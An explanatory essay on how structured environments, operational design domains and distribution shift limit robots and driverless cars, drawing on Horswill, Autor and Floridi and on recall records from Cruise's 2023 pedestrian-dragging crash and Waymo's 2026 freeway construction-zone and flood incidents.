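# How far the physical environment limits what embodied AI can do

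## What is environment structure, and in what sense could it be a limit?

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, a robot arm or a drone. Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, distinguish these systems from "virtual" AI by their ability to learn from the physical world, reason about it and act in it. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), an account of a panel at an automotive engineering congress, reports that people increasingly expect these systems to make decisions in "less structured settings".

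Environment structure means the regularities a machine relies on in its surroundings, such as lane markings, traffic signals, maps, flat floors and the rules that people nearby follow. Robots and driverless cars do best where such regularities are plentiful. This pattern may reflect a limit on what the machines can do, or only where people have so far chosen to use them.

### A warehouse floor and a stranger's kitchen

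Amazon uses a wheeled robot called Hercules in its warehouses to carry shelving units ("pods") to the employees who pick items for orders. A grid of coded markers covers the floor. As Amazon describes the system, Hercules reads the markers with a camera to find its position and locate any pod, while central planning software directs it overall. A forward-facing 3D camera helps it distinguish people, pods and other robots in its path, though it should meet few people, since only authorized specialists may enter the area. Hercules can therefore navigate by reading markers on a level floor, without a general ability to find its way around buildings.

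In a stranger's kitchen, the same robot would have no markers to give it a position and no pods to lift. Even with an arm, it would have little information to act on. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a collection of simulated kitchens for training and testing robots, includes a task in which a robot has to select a croissant from several kinds of pastry on the counter, place it on the cutting board, then fetch a jar of jam from the cabinet and set it alongside. The robot has to do this without a code that identifies the croissant or planning software that stores the jam's location.

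The kitchen does have structure, though. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, argue that an environment includes the conventions people keep up within it. People put cups back in cupboards and food back in the refrigerator, so nobody has to search the whole room for a cup. Some of this structure is invisible to any sensor. In their hospital example, sterility has no visible sign, so staff rely on the convention that a tongue depressor in a paper wrapper is clean and one in the bin is dirty. In their account, a cat and a person can share a physical kitchen but inhabit different "lifeworlds", because different features of the room matter to each.

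The kitchen has a lot of structure, but people made it for human use, and the warehouse robot can use almost none of it. Other machines can use more. *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (2026) presents a perception system, built from several large pretrained models, that estimates the position and orientation of objects across diverse kitchens without training for any particular one. Locating a mug is only part of handling it, but the warehouse robot needed markers to locate objects.

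### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

It is often hard to say which regularities in its environment a machine depends on, as the robot Polly shows. Polly roamed the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory in the early 1990s and offered visitors a simple tour (Horswill, 1993). The carpet there had no visible texture, so any textured patch in the camera image was probably an object standing on it. The floor was flat, so objects farther away appeared higher in the image. Polly's program could therefore trace each column of pixels upward from the bottom until it met texture, and use the height of that point as a rough measure of the free space in that direction. A more conventional design would have computed depth by matching features between two cameras, which takes far more computation, and a bare carpet has no features to match.

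Neither program would mention the flatness of the floor anywhere in its source code, as Horswill, in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, pointed out, except perhaps in a comment. His remedy was to work the assumptions out afterwards. Call the set of environments in which an agent works its habitat, *H*. Take a general mechanism *g* and turn it into a cheaper, specialized one, *s*, by a series of substitutions, each of which leaves the behavior unchanged so long as the environment meets some condition *C*. Then:

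*H*ₛ ⊇ *H*g ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

The specialized robot works at least wherever the general one works and all the conditions hold. For Polly, the conditions include a flat floor and a plain carpet. A broken condition removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the robot will fail. Polly's obstacle avoidance worked on most of the other floors where Horswill tried it. The exception was the ninth floor, which had a very shiny surface, and the robot braked for reflections of the ceiling lights.

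### Autor's two routes

Horswill's observation explained how one robot could be so simple, and the economist David Autor used a similar one to explain which jobs machines take over. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". A conventional program is a list of explicit instructions, so a task is hard to program when people follow its rules without being able to state them. Autor sees two ways for engineers to deal with this.

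One approach is environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings until the unstated skill is no longer necessary. Car factories use robots to install windshields on the assembly line, but repair firms send technicians, because removing a broken windshield and fitting a new one to an old frame requires too much on-the-spot adaptation. A less obvious example is the car itself, which works only on smooth paved surfaces. These hardly exist in nature, so people have paved a lot of land. Autor also describes the warehouse robots of Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012 to start its robotics business. The robots moved shelves across a level floor, and human workers did everything that required hands.

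The other route is machine learning. Suppose an engineer wants a program to recognize chairs. A rule that demands legs, a seat and a back will miss many chairs, and a looser rule will let in tables. A learning system infers the pattern from many labeled examples, so nobody has to state the rule. Autor had doubts about how far this would go, because a chair is something made for sitting on, and a system that only compares appearances may have trouble ruling out a traffic cone. He reported that some researchers expected learning to match or exceed human abilities, while others expected it to be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

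Autor classes Google's self-driving car as an example of environmental control, calling it "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks" than to a human driver. The car compared its sensor data with hand-curated maps showing the exact location of roads, signals and signs. It could brake or steer around pedestrians and other cars by itself. But if the fixed features differed from the map, for example because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic where the map had a signal, the car signaled its human operator to take over.

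That account describes the technology in 2014, and it relies on what computer scientists said about the car rather than on any test of it. It also doesn't distinguish between two possible reasons for the handover, which would look the same in either case. The car may have been unable to handle the police officer, or it may have been able to, at least some of the time, and its designers may have decided that a human should do it anyway.

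The routes can also be combined. In a 2015 reply to Autor on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher asked why engineers could not simplify an environment and then train a machine on data from it. Amazon's current warehouses look much like this. Autor had written that no viable robotic substitute existed for the human picker, but Amazon now has a robotic arm, Sparrow, that does part of that job. It uses computer vision and AI to identify individual items and move them from containers into totes, and other machines in the building bring the containers to it.

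### Floridi's envelopes

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) argues more broadly, in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, that people have spent decades adapting the world to machines of limited ability, largely without noticing. In his view, if driverless vehicles get around with less and less trouble, it is because their surroundings have come to suit them, not because engineers have finally produced something like human intelligence. He uses the term "enveloping" (others write "envelopment") for shaping a machine's surroundings so that it can succeed there despite limited abilities.

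*What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi 2019) uses the dishwasher as its standard example. The machine can do its job because its environment, a waterproof box that opens, fits its simple capacities, so nobody builds a humanoid robot to scrub dishes at the sink. Floridi describes this as turning a difficult task into a complex one. He measures difficulty by the skill a task requires, and complexity by the number of steps and amount of memory its computation takes. Machines handle complexity well but difficulty badly. People still contribute some skill by loading the racks, much as Kiva's human workers did by filling the shelves.

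The word "envelope" comes from robotics, and Floridi has used it in two senses. In 2011 he used it for the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach, which Floridi (2013) also calls the "reach envelope". By 2019 he was using it for the space within which a robot can work *successfully*. These regions differ because an arm may be able to reach a wine glass that it would break.

Floridi accepts that the amount of shaping an environment needs depends on the machine, and that machines with more sophisticated abilities need less of it. In 2019 he thought a driverless shuttle plausible at an airport, which is highly controlled, but not a driverless school bus in his own village, which has snow, missing signals and patchy satellite coverage. According to Amazon, its newer robot Proteus needs neither the floor stickers nor the fences that other mobile robots have, and it moves carts of packages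 in areas where people also work. This is a real gain in ability, but Proteus still depends on some structure, part of which a map and staff now provide. It navigates by a virtual map of the site, and employees known as floor monitors keep its area clear and look for spills. The Robot Report adds that it uses custom-made targets on the ground to align itself and find storage spots.

The floor monitors also raise a question of value. In Syndicate's symposium on Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the ethicist Alessandro Blasimme identifies the largest ethical problem as whether human well-being is the purpose of enveloping or whether people are also among its means.

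### When the surroundings differ from the training data

A machine that learns gets the regularities it relies on partly from its training data. These regularities may no longer hold when the conditions it meets in use differ from those it met in training and testing, a difference engineers call distribution shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) defines this formally as training data coming from one probability distribution, *P*train, and later data coming from a different one, *P*test.

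If *x* is the sensor input and *y* is the correct answer, a covariate shift changes *p*(*x*) but not *p*(*y* | *x*). A new kitchen may have odd lighting and unfamiliar cupboards, but whatever looks like a mug is still a mug. A concept shift changes *p*(*y* | *x*) itself. The same blue jar may hold sugar in one house and salt in the next, so the same image calls for a different action. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes label shift, in which the mix of answers changes but each kind of object looks the same as before, as in a household that owns forty glasses and two mugs.

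The change can also come from the robot itself. As a drone's motors wear out, a model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate. Changes can also happen during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness test for robot control models, has 22 shifts that are in place when a task begins, such as a different camera view or a changed scene, and 20 that occur partway through, such as an object that moves, a blocked view or a failing camera.

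*Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (2022) says that distribution shift usually worsens performance, which can be dangerous in a robot. But not every shift causes a failure. Distributions are suited to describing averages, such as a model's expected error over many cases. *A System-Level View* therefore adds the idea of a model's "domain of competence", meaning when and where one can trust its individual predictions. A new kitchen can be outside the training data but still inside the domain of competence, and the kitchen perception system above depends on this.

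### Three kinds of limit

"The robot can't work there" can refer to a performance limit, a permission limit or a physical limit. A performance limit is the set of conditions beyond which a machine does its task badly or fails. Horswill's habitat and the domain of competence are both attempts to describe this limit. A permission limit is the set of conditions beyond which an operator or regulator does not allow the machine to be used. For a driverless car, the main permission limit is its operational design domain, the stated road, place, speed, weather and traffic conditions for which its makers designed it. A physical limit is a barrier, such as a cage, a rail or a gap, that the machine cannot pass whatever its software commands.

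These limits often fall in different places. An operator may keep a machine out of streets it could handle, so its absence from a place is weak evidence that it would fail there. The opposite case, in which a machine is past its performance limit and nothing stops it, matters more for safety.

Polly did this regularly. Its designer, Horswill, had given it stored images of the laboratory's kitchen, and it recognized the room in eight out of ten trials when approaching from the east. After someone moved the water bottles in the doorway, it could no longer recognize the kitchen from that side. The robot kept moving even when it lost track of its position. In the worst case, it was at the western edge of the building while its software placed it east of its goal, and two of its control programs issued opposite course corrections. Horswill thought the robot should probably have a way to detect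 that it was lost, but he had not yet built one.

A permission limit may not help, because people tend to define it by place and time, while a machine's competence depends on many other things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a hospital robot that goes from dealing with medical staff to dealing with patients. If the hospital has approved it for the whole building, the robot can move from people it handles well to people it handles badly while staying within its permission limit.

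Physical limits hold more firmly, but they restrict where a machine can go, not how well it works there. If dirt on a floor marker gives a fenced warehouse robot a false position, the robot is past its performance limit, and the fence has no effect until the robot runs into it. The fence does protect people outside from the error, which is why some writers propose envelopment as a safety measure. Proteus works without a fence. Its sensors may or may not detect a spill in its path, and the other protection Amazon describes is a floor monitor who reaches the spill before the robot does.

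## How do operators decide where a driverless car may go?

The manufacturer of a driverless car specifies its operational design domain (ODD), and the operator then tries to keep the car inside it. The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving, is "specifically designed to function". It can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and features the road must have, such as clear lane markings, or must lack, such as construction work.

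A domain therefore records a decision by the manufacturer. Most of its limits reflect what the technology can do, but SAE International says in a footnote that some may reflect expected revenue or risk management. AVSC (2020), a safety consortium whose members included Ford, General Motors and Toyota, says in its guidance that no third party can work out a car's complete domain by testing it. A tester who finds that a car drives well in snow has learned about its performance limit, but the manufacturer still decides whether snow belongs to the domain.

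### Why Level 4 has a boundary and Level 5 has none

SAE's levels of automation describe how driving is divided between person and machine, from Level 0, where a person does all of it, to Level 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, while a human driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving under its stated conditions, called its domain, but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails or the car reaches the limit of its domain. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is normally a Level 4 vehicle. At Level 5 nobody has to be ready to take over either, and the domain has no limits.

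The difference between Levels 4 and 5 is thus a matter of definition. If a manufacturer extended a Level 4 system to a second city, then to snow, then to gravel roads, the system would stay at Level 4 until it had no design limits on place, weather or hour. A Level 5 car only has to manage roads in its region of the world that a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in an ordinary vehicle, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard also known as ISO 34503, is looser and describes a Level 5 domain as unlimited, with operation "possible everywhere".

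A system can reach a high level of automation without much ability. Driverless airport shuttles have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course and barriers keep everything else off it. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs far more ability. SAE International requires an accurate description of a system to include both its level and its domain.

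### What a domain contains

ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a common list of attributes from which to write a domain, sorted into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Examples of attributes | A limit someone might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things with a fixed position | Geofenced areas, school zones, road types, lane markings, signs, junctions | No roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, air, light and data connections | Rain, snow, wind, temperature, illumination | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour |
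| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the car itself | Other vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, the car's own speed | No more than 40 km/h in rain |

A few of the classifications are odd. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in the same place, even though it opens and closes, and mobile coverage is in the same class as the weather.

If a manufacturer names a zone, everything inside it belongs to the domain unless the manufacturer explicitly excludes it. Listing "rainfall" includes every intensity, so a manufacturer whose system can handle only light rain must say so. Limits can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a car may travel at 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain, and in another, the domain allows heavy rain for up to two minutes.

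ASAM, an industry body that develops standards for vehicle testing, accepts that no list of attributes can be complete, because nobody can specify every aspect of the world in advance. But it wants every attribute on the chosen list to be clearly inside or outside the domain, so that the car has a definite point at which to begin its fallback. ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD, a data format for describing domains so that software can process them.

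A domain may set limits on quantities the car doesn't measure. AVSC gives the example of a domain that permits "moderate rain", which its table puts at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 inches an hour. The car need not monitor rainfall. The label gives people a rough idea of when to expect service, and stands in for how much the rain obstructs the car's sensors. Hawkins's *Practical guidance*, a safety guide from the University of York, gives a similar example in which a camera may work poorly in bright sunlight at an oblique angle, so the domain should describe the lighting. Someone has to translate the sensors' limits into approximate descriptions of weather and daylight.

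AVSC recommends that a developer start from particular streets rather than types of road, such as "minor arterials", because authorities apply such labels inconsistently. The developer maps a network, records its fixed features and local weather, tests the car there to find what it should avoid, and then writes the description. If the route or the service changes, the developer repeats the process.

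### How a domain is enforced

The operator draws a geofence, a boundary on a digital map, and before the car moves, the routing software excludes any trip that would cross it. In normal operation, a Level 4 vehicle stays inside its geofence whenever the system is driving. Because the geofence exists only in software, it limits where the car is allowed to drive rather than where it physically can.

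The map also restricts where the car may go inside the boundary. AVSC's sample domain for downtown Detroit excludes the blocks around the police department, and the operator works with the local transportation department to remove work zones from the network as needed. The *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), from the map-data industry group NDS Association, describes this as a main use of maps, which supply the location-specific information that helps a driving system stay within its domain.

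To decide whether to send a car out, staff can compare the weather with the car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. They can then hold the car back or lower its maximum speed. ISO 34503 allows either the dispatcher or the car to make the comparison. The information may come from the car's own sensors, other vehicles or the operations center.

The car has to keep making this comparison on the road because conditions can change during a trip. ISO calls the conditions around the car at a given moment the "current operational domain". The car should detect an approaching boundary early enough to act, perhaps by slowing down or starting to look for a place to stop. Not every lapse in the required conditions counts as leaving the permitted domain, though. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short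 stretch where they are obscured. It continues by using its map, its other sensors and the vehicle in front. When the lines disappear again for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car has to make that judgment without such a person, and whether a runtime monitor, the component that checks the conditions, can make it reliably is a separate problem.

If the car can't continue, it performs a fallback and stops in a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. During the fallback, the car may drive outside its domain for a while. This is sometimes unavoidable, such as when the rain that put the car outside its domain is also falling at the nearest parking space.

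The definition does not specify where the car should stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two contrasting examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might stop immediately.

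A post on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this flexibility makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, then every system that can stop achieves it, and every Level 3 system becomes a Level 4 system. The post proposes judging the stop by what the road and the rest of the vehicle would allow. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, stopping in the traffic lane is the best any driver could do. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to see whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may again be the best it can do. But this stop counts as a failure of the driving system, because the vehicle itself could have reached the shoulder. This standard seems right, and it matters because a car stopped in a lane is a hazard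 to the traffic behind it.

ISO (2024) sets minimum requirements for the stopping maneuver but does not cover how a car detects a failure or decides to begin the maneuver, because the industry has not agreed how to classify the cases that can trigger it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, China's mandatory standard published in July 2026 is more specific on one point, requiring a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes on its way to a stop if the person inside fails to take over.

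### A day in Port Ellery

Suppose a company runs robotaxis in Port Ellery, an invented American city. Its domain, in the style of AVSC's Detroit sample, might read:

> The service runs day and night on mapped streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less between the harbor and Tenth Avenue, including the ramps to the harbor bridge. It excludes the hospital forecourt and any roadworks the city has reported. It operates in rain of up to 0.3 inches an hour, but not in snow or through standing water, and drives at no more than 25 mph when the road is wet. It requires a mobile data connection. It shares the road with cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.

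The morning forecast predicts light rain from ten o'clock and heavy rain between three and four, and the city has announced that it will close the eastbound bridge ramp all day. Before the first car leaves, staff remove the ramp from the map and refuse any booking that would run past a quarter to three. Problems that arise during the day are harder to handle.

| Change | Can staff know before dispatch? | Who detects it |
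|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain at three, as forecast | Yes | Staff, from the forecast |
| Eastbound ramp closed, with notice | Yes | Staff, from the city |
| Light rain at ten | Partly: the forecast gives a rough time | Each car, as its road gets wet |
| Westbound ramp closed at noon, without notice | No | The first car to reach it |
| Cloudburst at half past one, not in the forecast | No | Cars already on the road |
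| Dead traffic light at five | No | The first car to reach it |

A car carrying a passenger may find cones across a ramp that its map shows as open. If its operating domain excludes only roadworks that the city has reported, and nobody has reported these, the car is still formally inside its domain. SAE's vocabulary also treats unannounced construction as inside the domain. In its example, the car alerts a remote person that it can't proceed, and that person supplies a new path. Once the first car has reported the cones, staff can take the ramp off the map so that cars sent out later don't plan routes through it.

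The cloudburst is harder to handle because it affects all the cars at once. They have no rain gauges, so each car judges the rain by how much it degrades the sensors, and some will reach their limit sooner than others. Staff stop new trips, and the cars already carrying passengers all look for somewhere to pull over on the same streets within a few minutes. If the company had included a two-minute allowance for heavy rain in the domain, some of them could have finished their trips.

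At five, a fault turns off the traffic light at Quay Street and Fourth. Neither the geofence nor the forecast accounts for this. The domain doesn't mention dead signals, so under ISO's rule for zones they are included, and the car has to handle the junction. In much of the United States, a driver must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. The car has to tell a dark signal from one that is hidden behind a bus or washed out by low sun, then take its turn among human drivers, who may not follow the rule. If it can't do both, it will probably stop at the junction and block it.

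### A declaration backed by tests

A domain is the manufacturer's declaration of what it intends the car to handle, so a car may handle dead traffic signals poorly even if its domain includes them, by default or on purpose. SAE's vocabulary provides no further assurance, because the document contains no requirements and no assessment of how well any system performs.

The evidence that a car can drive itself safely in its operating domain has to come from tests. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the car should refuse to start driving itself. Regulators have begun to ask for more. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulation, track tests and real-world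 driving with a safety case, a documented argument that the system can do the whole driving task safely. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that manufacturers must describe the domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. They must also monitor their cars in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

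Let *D* be the declared domain and *C* the set of conditions that the car really does handle acceptably, its domain of competence. The manufacturer's claim is then:

*D* ⊆ *C*

Conditions in *D* but outside *C* are dangerous because the street is on the map and the weather is within limits, so nothing prompts a car that checks only the declared conditions to stop.

Tests can check the claim only in a sample of conditions. A domain with just ten attributes, each with four possible values, has 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Each combination contains many different situations, because a domain lists who may be on the road without describing what they do. ASAM and ISO use a separate term, "scenario", for a description that includes behavior. The single entry "pedestrians" in Port Ellery's domain covers both a person waiting at the curb and a person whom another car has just thrown into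 the lane.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The second of these happened in San Francisco on the night of October 2, 2023. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that has since closed its robotaxi service, was then carrying passengers there in driverless cars. The fullest account is the report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise published it in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing near Fifth and Market streets, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and came to a stop.

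The car then moved off again because its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic. It dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Quinn Emanuel, it could have gone as far as 100 feet, but it detected an imbalance among its wheels and shut itself down. Exponent found that her feet and lower legs were visible to one of the side cameras from the impact until the final stop, but the software never classified or tracked her as a person. She survived with severe injuries.

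Cruise's permits allowed the car to be on that street at that hour, so a check on place or time would have found no violation. The car dragged the woman during its fallback, the step meant to make it safe when something else has gone wrong. Pulling out of a live lane is often the better choice and, according to the Stanford post, is normally expected of a Level 4 car. Here the car should have stayed where it was. Choosing correctly depended on detecting where the woman was, and the car had already lost track of her. A fallback that involves driving needs working perception, but bad perception may be the reason for the fallback.

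California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of first showing officials a video that left out the car's second movement, when it dragged a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise staff had meant to play the full video, that connection problems had probably disrupted playback in some meetings, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their collision software so they would stay stopped after a similar crash.

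## What have driverless cars done when the road changed?

When a road changes in a way a driverless car's software can't handle, the car can drive on into a place where it shouldn't be, or stop and block the people behind it. The best-documented recent cases of both involve Waymo, a robotaxi company that grew out of the Google car Autor described and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

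Much of the evidence comes from recall reports. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns all its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or no longer sending them to certain roads. The reports give dates and causes that an outsider could hardly find, but Waymo writes them. They are also better evidence of how the cars fail than of how often, because they leave out the times a car handled the same situation well. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week and, by its own figures, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

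### Closed freeway lanes, April to June 2026

Roadworks are awkward for a car that relies on a detailed map. The lane and its painted lines may still match the map, with only a sign or a row of cones to show that the lane is closed. Workers may be on foot behind the cones.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In the earliest cases it later reported to the regulator, one car on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. A recall followed, and Waymo stated in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that the cars "did not recognize" the signs.

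Waymo also called the Phoenix zones "pre-planned", so in principle staff could have taken the closed ramps off the map before any car set out, as the staff in Port Ellery did. Waymo did not explain in the filing why that didn't happen. Once a car's route leads over a closed ramp, only the car's own perception can keep it out, and in Phoenix that failed too. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them.

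On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the driving system had failed to recognize the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

These are separate faults. With the first, the software has no record that the lane is closed. With the second, it may have detected the cones but given more weight to something else, such as a truck merging from the other side, so that the space between the cones looked safer. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, said in a Washington Times report (2026) that the "Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". That fits the second fault better, though a passenger can't see what the software has detected.

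Waymo restricted freeway driving again after May 18, and on June 8 it decided to recall the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human. The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, described a planned remedy. The amended version of July 2 describes the software Waymo installed between June 16 and June 29, which is better at recognizing freeway construction zones and ranks them higher relative to other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside a zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.

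Waymo also made changes outside the car, improving how it identifies planned roadworks and expanding remote assistance for cars already in a roadworks zone. In remote assistance, staff elsewhere answer queries from a car's software or suggest a path when the software has low confidence about how to proceed.

The remedy closely matches the stated causes. However, the lower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles apply only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so they can't help a car that has missed the cones altogether.

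Accounts differ on when Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, while Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. The filing is the more direct source, and Waymo submitted it on July 2, a week after the date it gives. Late July may be when passengers could book freeway trips again, which would make both dates correct.

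### The same fault in the autumn

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

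The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead of them where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Rivers reports that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get around the patrol vehicles before the police blocked the shoulder too.

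No sign or marking on the road explains a traffic break. Hogan had not heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed back when a patrol car began swerving ahead. The police rely on a convention of the kind Agre and Horswill described, that drivers don't overtake an officer who is swerving like this. Road crews rely on it too, since they may be standing in lanes they believe are empty. The June software had improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described that improvement only for cars that detect a possible construction zone. A traffic break may have no cones, which may be one reason the improvement didn't help here.

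On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The agency called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson says the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

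By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had also restricted freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists the five areas that lost the service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless cars still use ordinary streets. Before it lifts the order, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

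Waymo filed a new recall on November 19 because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers says the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. The June recall was smaller partly because it left out cars that couldn't use freeways without a driver. On November 30, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

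Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", and there were no injuries or collisions. The dates make "isolated" hard to accept. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on a single day, as did all seven of the Bay Area entries in May. Of the eleven in the autumn, three happened on November 5 and three on November 9. Waymo's cars share their software, so a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas if one human driver misreads the cones, the next may well read them correctly.

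The usual way to prevent a repeat is for the first car to report what it found, as in Port Ellery. But a car can't report a closure it hasn't recognized. On Route 101, three cars entered the closure before the rest were kept away.

The June software clearly didn't solve the problem, and that was enough for the DMV, but it is harder to tell whether the software helped at all. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries in about five weeks of spring, and Rivers gives 11 for about six weeks of autumn. The rate may have fallen, since the fleet grew from about 3,800 vehicles to about 4,500 in between, but neither total is adjusted for miles driven or work zones passed without trouble.

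### A flood that the car detected

The cars in the Phoenix cases missed a sign, but an empty Waymo vehicle noticed the hazard on April 20, 2026, when it reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In Waymo's words in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The section was untraversable. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) places the problem in San Antonio, Texas.

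Better recognition might not have prevented this, because the system had already classed the water as possibly impassable when the car drove in. Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", where the car may slow but not stop when it detects such water. It didn't explain why fast and slow roads differ. A plausible reason is that traffic behind could hit a stationary car on a fast road, so the software may require more certainty before it stops. Slowing down looks like a compromise between the risk of being hit and the risk of entering the water, but it is a poor one in deep water, where the car can lose control even at low speed.

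On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated May 11, lists this as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles and describes the final remedy as still under development.

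The new limit is a proxy, like the "moderate rain" in AVSC's guidance. Waymo excluded conditions in which floods are likely. It could not exclude only flooded roads, because nobody knows beforehand which roads will flood, and the car's own decision at the edge of the water had already failed. The excluded conditions must include many hours and streets that stay dry, and they leave out floods that weather doesn't cause, such as one from a burst water main on a clear day.

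### School buses and police officers

Some changes last only a minute and don't alter the road itself. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers have to wait until it withdraws the arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 citations for the same behavior, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). None of the incidents involved a collision.

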